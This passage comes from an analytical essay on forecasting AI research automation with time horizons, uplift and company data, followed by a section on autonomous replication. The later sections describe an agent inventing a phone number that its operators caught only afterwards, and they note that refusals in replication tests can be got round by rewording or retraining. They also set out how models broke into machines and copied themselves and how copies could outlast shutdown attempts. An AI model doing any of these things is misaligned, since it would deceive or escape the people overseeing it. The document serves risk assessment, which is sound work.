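The uplift method extrapolates the gain over working without AI, which is the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, the same calculation would give April 2030. The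 method replaces uncertainty about the finish line with uncertainty about the current uplift, which companies can at least try to measure.

The horizon, uplift and revenue methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

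Lifland and his co-authors inferred from METR's November 2026 findings about Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In their August forecast, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then below 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

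The group's simple extrapolations, none of which uses a time horizon, range from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure. That date deserves less weight because it depends on a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a bad prediction. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

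METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) does not use time horizons. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, found the AI Futures Model too sensitive to how horizons grow, and used 8 parameters instead of its 33. His model's main quantity is f, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, people spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so they get through their work 1/(1 − f) times as fast. They work 2 times as fast when AI automates half the tasks, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

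Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. How quickly it rises is mostly guesswork. In his parameter range, raising f from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The date depends most on this range and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Kwa put little weight on the exact year and made deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates everything. His starting point also looks out of date, because Cotra thinks Anthropic's researchers may now have an uplift of about ten, which in this model would mean that f had already reached 90% there.

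### Why doubling the horizon does not double automation

A time horizon is based on whether an AI finishes tasks, but a researcher's speed depends on how long people still spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the result. According to METR's January note, converting a horizon into a speed-up would require measuring this time for tasks of various lengths, using screen recordings or detailed logs.

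Suppose a coding task takes a researcher eight hours by hand. With an AI, the researcher spends half an hour writing instructions and an hour checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the AI failed. Assume that the AI works instantly and that checking catches every failure. An AI with an 8-hour horizon fails half the time, so the researcher spends 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 hours on average and works 1.45 times as fast. An AI with a 16-hour horizon and the same slope fails a third of the time, which reduces the average to about 4.2 hours and raises the speed-up to 1.92 times.

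Doubling the horizon has made the researcher only about a third faster. If the better model's remaining failures were more complicated and took ten hours to fix instead of eight, the speed-up would be only 1.66. Even an AI that never failed would leave 1.5 hours of human work, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.3 however long the horizon becomes.

Coding is also only part of researchers' work. Kwa (2026) assumes it took about half their time before AI, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. He gives coding and other work a power of one half each, so researcher uplift is the square root of the coding speed-up. A coding speed-up of 1.92 therefore gives a researcher uplift of 1.39.

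Other formulas give different answers because researchers may respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on it or on whatever now slows them down. Kwa found that this matters little if the estimate starts from how much code researchers produce instead of how fast they write it. For an eightfold rise in code, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across the range he considers plausible, provided that the new code is as useful per line as the old.

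### From researcher uplift to faster progress

AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Cotra's simple model includes computing power in both of its steps.

Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Redwood Research's Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and algorithmic progress goes a times as fast, overall progress goes at

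⅔ × a + ⅓

times its old pace. For this to equal 2, a must be 2.5. If algorithms supplied only half of progress, a would have to be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about how much progress has sped up and how much of that is due to AI.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

a = √(labour × experiment compute)

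Here each input is expressed as a multiple of its level without AI. If AI does not change experiment compute, labour must rise by a factor of a². Doubling overall progress therefore requires between 2² and 3² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share, it requires 2.5², or 6.25 times.

The result depends heavily on how much labour matters. Greenblatt prefers a power of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which lowers the required uplift to 5.3. He also considers labour powers of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give about 21 and 3.7. He understands the AI Futures Model to imply about 8. Kwa's figure of 3.5 also uses a labour power of 0.55, but it is lower because it leaves out the step for training compute and covers only the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress.

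Experiment compute may not keep following its earlier trend either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to increase their experiment compute to match. If labour and experiment compute both rose by a factor of 2.5, algorithmic progress would too, so labour would not need to rise by a factor of 6.25.

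A harder objection is that labour may be a poor substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the Cobb-Douglas formula as the middle case between inputs that easily replace each other and inputs that hold each other back. Under this formula, progress can grow without limit as labour increases, even if compute is fixed. An essay with a similar title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates the limits under other formulas. With the value that Epoch AI used for how well labour replaces compute, unlimited labour could make software progress about 6 times as fast, and making it 2.5 times as fast would take about 11 times as much labour. Near the pessimistic end of the economic estimates, the limit is twice as fast, which no amount of labour would quite reach.

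Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI able to do all the research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Given software's two-thirds share of progress, overall progress would be 5.7 times as fast at the median but only 1.7 times as fast at the low end. The pace of overall progress will therefore probably double before full automation, but it might not double even then.

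All these figures describe the moment when progress speeds up. Staying at the faster pace is harder, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. Hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the pace. Cotra therefore thinks a company some months into a doubled pace may need an uplift of about ten, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

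The table applies Cotra's model to the eight-hour coding task to show how much of a longer time horizon's effect is lost before it reaches overall AI progress. It assumes that AI helps only with coding, that compute for experiments follows its previous trend, and that algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

| 50% horizon | Failures on the task | Researcher's time | Coding speed-up | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
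|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 5.5 h | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 16 hours | 33% | 4.2 h | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 32 hours | 20% | 3.1 h | 2.58 | 1.61 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| No failures | 0% | 1.5 h | 5.33 | 2.31 | 1.52 | 1.35 |

Quadrupling the horizon from 8 hours to 32 raises the pace of progress by about a tenth. To double the pace through coding alone, the researcher would need an uplift of 6.25, which requires a coding speed-up of 39. That leaves 12 minutes per eight hours of coding work to instruct the AI, check its code and fix errors. If the AI sped up every part of the job equally, the researcher would have 77 minutes per eight hours of work. A model with a work-month horizon would miss both targets if people still needed 90 minutes to instruct it and check its output for the same amount of work.

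## Measured research speed-up inside AI companies

In the coding-only model above, a 32-hour time horizon makes AI progress about 18% faster. In November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimated speed-up was therefore much larger than the coding-only model predicts for that horizon. Data from OpenAI and Google complicate this comparison, because agents there complete much shorter tasks than their benchmark results suggest.

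### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's report. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

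The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
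|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

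The estimate also depends on whether the calculation includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but data from internal models rule this out. Including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku model, to 1.9. A regulator who can test only released models could therefore miss an acceleration of this size for some time.

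METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is going at 1.9 times its old pace, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and his co-authors inferred the same figure. METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so AI's share was probably smaller at first.

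METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of Anthropic's speed-up must therefore have come from people working with AI. This weakens any argument that progress will not speed up much until an AI's time horizon is long enough for it to run a whole research project.

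### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic was allowed to redact anything non-public and redacted most of METR's best evidence. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

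Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) attributes the conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

In one case, the public can compare Anthropic's private and published accounts. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would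 have been more informative than "less than two". The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would have inferred a lower figure.

Bot Mutiny lists some other problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders have to take more of the estimate on trust than they would with a published experiment, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

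### Comparing the acceleration with the horizon

The best public time horizon originally doubled every six to seven months, but by November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months. By this measure, the pace of progress increased by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, close to the figure from Anthropic's index.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because METR changed its tasks between the two horizon measurements and the baseline periods differ. Both measures also come from well-specified tasks with clear answers, so they could be misleading in the same way. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further progress.

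Horizon length was much less useful for predicting how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They knew the horizon data, so their forecasts should have been closer if a horizon of 12 or 27 hours implied a particular speed-up.

Part of the explanation is probably that the coding-only model ignores researchers' use of AI to monitor experiments and analyse results, and their ability to run many agents at once. METR's public horizon also doesn't cover two advantages that Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says companies have: unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and vastly more computing power to run their AIs than ordinary users have.

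Estimates of researcher uplift at Anthropic leave its size uncertain. According to Cotra, staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12 times, close to the roughly tenfold speed-up her model requires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa based his estimate of researcher uplift on the same code figure, and other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Self-reports call for particular caution because developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

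### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published more detail about individual tasks than Anthropic has. In a November 18, 2026 report, OpenAI measured how often its agents finish the research work that staff give them. Without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presented this as a sign that AI development could get faster.

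A success rate of 46% implies a 50% time horizon of about 2.4 hours, if each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as in the earlier examples. This calculation uses a typical task length of about 2.8 hours for a person, the geometric mean of two and four. The March figure implies a horizon of about 50 minutes. So OpenAI's agents went from just under the one-hour boundary to well above it in eight months, but remained far below a workday.

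Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. If tasks of both kinds also take people about 2.8 hours, the same calculation gives a horizon of more than 10 hours for checking training runs, which is past the workday boundary, and just under an hour for the inference code, which is below the lowest boundary. At METR's current doubling time, a horizon would take about a year to grow from the lower figure to the higher one.

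A single average therefore leaves out much of what matters for research automation. Agents may already save a lot of time if checking training runs used to take up much of a researcher's day, but very little if inference code is what holds a project up. The average also changes when researchers give agents a different mix of work, even if the agents stay the same.

OpenAI's September report gives the share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which people had to step in, but press accounts differ on whose hours these were. Fortune (2026) describes tasks that took agents four to eight hours, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes tasks that would take a person that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so the tasks in Fortune's version could take a person days. eWeek's version fits better with the November data, which OpenAI grouped by human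 time.

The success rates also depend on which tasks OpenAI counted. The Rundown AI notes that the charts in the September report leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figure also leaves them out, and they made up a fifth of all tasks, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%.

Data on research output have similar problems. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had also grown substantially, so the contribution of agents is hard to isolate. eWeek adds that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Fortune reports that a few people run many agents while most use them sparingly, and Udinmwen puts the highest spending by a single researcher at up to $23,000 a day. But several internal teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers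 with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. This saves time, little of which would show up in a success rate for delegated tasks.

A success rate is also hard to convert into a speed-up because an intervention can be anything from a short hint to a complete rewrite. For example, a researcher might spend half an hour on instructions and checking for a task that takes three hours by hand. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, the work would go 1.4 times as fast as before if the researcher did every failed task entirely by hand, and 3.9 times as fast if half an hour of help were enough to rescue each failed attempt.

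### Google's assessment

Google reached a much more cautious conclusion than METR did at Anthropic. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that some components of the work are being automated but that humans remain involved.

The second point is also true of Anthropic, where METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own. The disagreement is about how much partial automation speeds up research overall. Google could be further behind in using AI for research, or it could be applying a stricter standard, since "end-to-end" may cover stages that AI has hardly changed. METR's assessment can't settle this because it covered only Anthropic.

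### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compares that estimate with the length of task that agents inside the companies complete 80% of the time. This comparison gives the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google mentioned earlier. When he uses the original *AI 2027* scenario instead of METR's chart, the ratios are 111 and 114.

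Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, and these tend to be tidier than researchers' actual work. He credits METR with recognising the problem and trying to fix it. His comparison uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Some of Naam's larger ratios look vulnerable to the objection that the index is a poor way to estimate a horizon. For the best models on September 1, his reconstruction gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. But Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of about 27 hours in November at 50% success. By METR's rule of thumb, that means nearly 7 hours at 80% success, a quarter of Naam's reconstruction.

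Even so, most of the gap remains when METR's own measurement replaces the index. That measurement, nearly 7 hours, is about 25 times the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI and 45 times the 9 minutes for Google. The choice of index therefore explains the ratios above 100, but not the ratios of 33 and 41.

The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents have a horizon of about 2.4 hours, so METR's 27 hours is only about 11 times as long. Success inside OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, but agents also fail a surprising number of very short ones. Benchmarks can therefore seem to exaggerate by a factor of 10 or 30, depending largely on the success rate chosen.

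Impossible tasks could produce this pattern. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. The model from earlier sections has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If 15% of its tasks at every length were impossible, it would need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 5.6 hours. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

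METR's suite contains some faulty tasks too, but METR looks for them and can exclude them. Nobody screens a researcher's requests in the same way. Agents may fail many short tasks because the tasks are impossible or because the agents are unreliable, and the published success rates don't show which. OpenAI or Google could find out by having people attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed. The answer matters for forecasts because better models can be more reliable but still can't complete impossible tasks.

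The success rate on delegated tasks can also mislead, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. They are likely to try harder ones as agents improve, so the rate could stay flat while the agents get much better. It could also overstate the agents' ability if researchers keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what researchers do.

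Naam's claim that the gap is growing rests on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon. It is less clear whether the gap is growing at the 50% horizon. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and November means the horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months. But Naam's 16-minute figure implies that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. In that case, the same rise in success requires a larger increase in horizon, and the doubling time is just over three months. The data are therefore compatible with OpenAI's agents either falling behind METR's trend or keeping up with it.

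A last reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's 46% came half a year later, on tasks of only two to four hours. The companies select and score their tasks differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a large lead for Anthropic. Naam's point about transparency is strong here, because Anthropic could test this reply by publishing success rates by task length.

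Naam makes a good case that METR's horizon should not be read as the length of research task that an agent can reliably take over. His argument is less convincing as a case that AI can't be speeding up research much. Researchers can benefit a lot from an agent that needs help half the time, and METR found a large speed-up at a company where AI still could not do the most important work alone.

### What long, checkable tasks leave out

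On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Kinniment and colleagues found them weaker on tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing the AI evaluations described earlier. People have to grade these designs because no program can decide whether they are worth using. A 27-hour horizon on tasks that a program can check therefore gives little idea of how well a model would design an evaluation.

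Results also differ widely among tasks that a program can score. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

In a July note, METR (2026) reported much weaker results on a related task, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It measured their progress in dollars rather than hours, using what it calls an expenditure horizon. After more than $10,000 of spending in these early runs, METR estimated the horizon at between zero and $3,000. The runs predate the latest models, so this figure may already be too low. METR also pointed out that most benchmarks for AI research have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours, and that the problems often don't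 resemble work at the leading companies.

These results fit with METR's finding that the pace of research at Anthropic doubled, if people still supply most of the ideas and AI helps them try those ideas faster. This could greatly speed up research, but only until the supply of good ideas becomes the main constraint. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered a shortage of good ideas.

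### Which band the research agents were in

The answer depends on whose tasks and which success rate a regulator uses. The OpenAI figure for a 50% success rate is based on the assumption that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

| Measurement, autumn 2026 | Success rate | Horizon | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks, best public models | 50% | up to 27 h | workday to work week |
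| The same, by METR's rule of thumb | 80% | nearly 7 h | hour to workday |
| OpenAI's delegated research tasks | 50% | about 2.4 h | hour to workday |
| OpenAI's internal work, Naam's calculation | 80% | 16 min | under an hour |
| Google's internal work, Naam's calculation | 80% | 9 min | under an hour |

If a legal duty about automated research had applied only to models with a time horizon of at least one work week on METR's tasks, no public model would have triggered it by the time METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Even a one-hour threshold would not have covered OpenAI's or Google's agents if the law had measured them on the companies' internal work at an 80% success rate. For automated research, the work-week and work-month boundaries are too high to warn of the first doubling in the pace of progress.

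It is harder to say which horizon would have been low enough. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by early March 2026. AI probably became the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration between late 2025 and October 2026, as public horizons rose from a few hours to about a day of continuous human work. That range covers three doublings and is based on a single company.

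Anthropic's researchers may also have been using more advanced models than the public ones. At the current doubling time, an internal model about two months ahead of a public model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 40-hour horizon. Anthropic may therefore have reached the work-week boundary internally before any public model did.

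## Task length and autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that an AI obtains and keeps the resources to run copies of itself without human help. By contrast, an AI that speeds up research still works inside a company, where people pay for its computers and can switch it off. The argument from task length should apply better to replication than to research, because no skilled person is there to do the long parts, but it is hard to apply because much of the work has no clear length.

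### Copying, upkeep and survival

In METR's "rogue replication" threat model, an AI must acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives a similar list: earning money, acquiring computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures.

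Researchers often use "self-replication" to mean something much narrower than autonomous replication, so this section separates three abilities. Copying means getting a model's files onto another machine and starting it there. Upkeep means keeping the copies running and paid for. Survival means keeping them running while people try to shut them down. Cloud companies routinely copy models without danger, and a copy on a rented server stops running if nobody pays for the server.

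The three can trade off against each other. An AI that breaks into a server avoids paying for it, but the server's owner will want it back. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could instead buy access to a model from commercial providers under a pseudonym, without copying any weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would then depend on companies that could cut it off.

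### Copying a model to another machine

The 2025 evidence on autonomous replication appeared to conflict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the case for replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed disagreed. In one, the open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts. The other, RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

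The conflict mostly disappears once copying is separated from the other steps of replication. The researchers who tested Qwen gave it direct access to the target machine, so it only had to copy itself. RepliBench also tested obtaining resources and persisting. According to Grey and Segerie, models were weakest at passing identity checks, setting up lasting deployments, and getting past realistic security.

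*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested a harder form of copying, in which agents first had to break into a machine. Each agent then had to transfer a model and the software that runs it, and get the copy to answer a request. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied an open Qwen model instead.

The table shows the results for models with a known time horizon. The figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread. The last column uses the earlier rule that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success to calculate the human completion time that would produce the observed success rate.

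| Model | 50% horizon | Working copies, excluding refusals | Implied human completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 20 min | 2 of 36 (6%) | 23 h |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 0 of 47 (0%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 6 of 37 (16%) | 25 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 29 of 36 (81%) | 3 h |

Success rose with the horizon among the Claude models, but their results imply different lengths for the task. If it took a person 24 hours, Opus 4.6 should have succeeded about a third of the time. If it took three hours, Opus 4 should have succeeded in about 31% of its runs instead of 6%. Measurement error could explain part of the mismatch, since a horizon of 66 hours, the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, would imply a 16-hour task. But GPT-5 never produced a working copy, despite having a longer horizon than Opus 4. A horizon averages over many tasks and can be a poor predictor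 of success on any one of them.

The results for individual steps show more clearly what held the models back. Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, then usually failed to get an answer from the copy. Hacking was therefore not the obstacle for either model on these easy targets. Among the open models, later failures typically came from transfers timing out or agents filling their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The context window does limit length, but that limit depends on how much text the agent produces, not on how long the task would take a person.

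Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and some of that was spent waiting for files to transfer (about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model). In one demonstration, the small open model Qwen3.6-27B broke into three machines in turn, starting a copy on each that attacked the next. The chain crossed three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. Nobody, including Air and colleagues, has timed people on this task, but a skilled person could probably make one such copy within a few hours.

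The targets were much easier than real ones. Each had a single simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew the target's address, and the machine already had the specialised chips that a large model needs. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable machines with such chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and a longer time horizon would not increase the number of these machines.

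However, smaller models could replicate on a wider range of machines. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre chip and produced a working copy in 33% of its runs, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) cites an October 2026 Anthropic article titled "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter".

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, which complicates the comparison. Its success rate is 33% if those runs are excluded and 15% if they count as failures. The higher figure is the better measure of ability, because someone who wants a model to replicate can reword the request or retrain an open model to stop refusing.

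### Twenty stages, with and without retries

Full replication involves many more steps than copying, and small failure rates compound. Suppose replication has twenty essential stages and an AI completes each one 95% of the time. If the AI can't retry any of them, its chance of completing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

If the AI can retry each stage once, it fails a stage only when both attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, that happens 0.25% of the time, and the AI's overall chance of success rises to 95%. But METR's repeated runs showed that attempts are often not independent. In the last two rows of the table, some failures are permanent, and the AI can retry the others until it succeeds.

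| Retries | Chance of completing all twenty stages |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One per stage, independent | 95% |
| Two per stage, independent | over 99% |
| Unlimited, but half of failures are permanent | 60% |
| Unlimited, but four fifths of failures are permanent | 44% |

Why a stage fails therefore matters more than how many tries the AI gets. The AI can easily restart a dropped file transfer, but a frozen bank account or a call to the police may end the whole attempt. If five of the twenty stages allowed no retry and the rest allowed one, the overall chance of success would be about 75%.

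RepliBench scores also depend on retries. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when the best time horizon was about an hour, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. A task counts as a success if any of ten attempts works, so if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of single tries would score 50%. A model that had to pass four stages at that level would complete all four 6% of the time with ten tries at each stage, and about once in 50,000 with one try at each.

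*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates replication ability by combining success rates on separate steps, such as retrieving weights and copying files between machines. This method can miss failures between steps. In the study by Air and colleagues, the larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent it was supposed to start found the model's files in only 26%. The biggest loss came when the model handed over the work, although neither step was especially hard by itself.

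Assuming a constant 95% reliability per stage is also a simplification, because an agent's reliability may change during a job. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* finds that correlation between repeated runs biases estimates of these changes.

### Keeping copies running and paid for

A copy's upkeep never ends, but most of it consists of short jobs. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. If a copy earned $20 for each hour-long freelance job, it would need 37 to 73 jobs a month to pay its rent. Under METR's rule for separable work, these count as repeated one-hour tasks, and the best models passed a one-hour horizon in 2025.

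The harder parts are getting an account, a payment method and customers. A person can open a bank account in less than an hour, but only because they have an identity to show the bank, so an AI's difficulty there has little to do with the length of the task. The time horizon is more relevant to repairs, since tracing a fault in a running system can take days. METR's hardware-failure task, one of its examples longer than 20 hours, is this kind of work.

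Few tests cover upkeep from start to finish. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades copying and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5, but leaves out earning money and buying computing power because these are complicated to simulate. Its tasks reach only level 2 on either scale, which covers copying to a neighbouring environment and scheduling a program to restart. Eight models completed 26 of 40 tasks. GPT-5 passed two of its five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five. Each task would probably take a skilled person minutes, so length can't explain GPT-5's failures, though each model seems to have had only one attempt at each task.

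Some evidence from outside the laboratory is more impressive. Bollinger and colleagues describe CRUX, a project in which an agent developed an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one unnecessary human intervention. The agent cut its running costs tenfold without being prompted. It also invented a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and its operators noticed only when they read the logs afterwards. A made-up detail may get an agent through one form but could make it fail a later identity check.

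Replication skills and time horizons rose over the same period in AISI's tests. Air and colleagues cite AISI figures in which success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts success on hour-long software tasks at under 5% in late 2023 and over 40% two years later. General progress could have raised both, so the correlation doesn't establish that longer time horizons improve replication skills. AISI also cautions that replication skills have improved only in controlled, simplified environments.

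### Lasting against people who try to shut copies down

Survival has no natural human completion time, because the task never ends and its difficulty depends on the opponents. A copy with a 95% chance of surviving each week has only a 7% chance of surviving a year. If nobody is looking for it, the same copy might run for years with no more skill.

An AI with many copies can persist even if no single copy lasts long. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats persistence as a race in which an AI survives if it creates new copies faster than others remove them. If defenders remove 5% of copies a week, each copy has to produce a replacement only about every 20 weeks to keep the population steady. By this reasoning, an AI that is too unreliable to keep one server running for a year could still persist.

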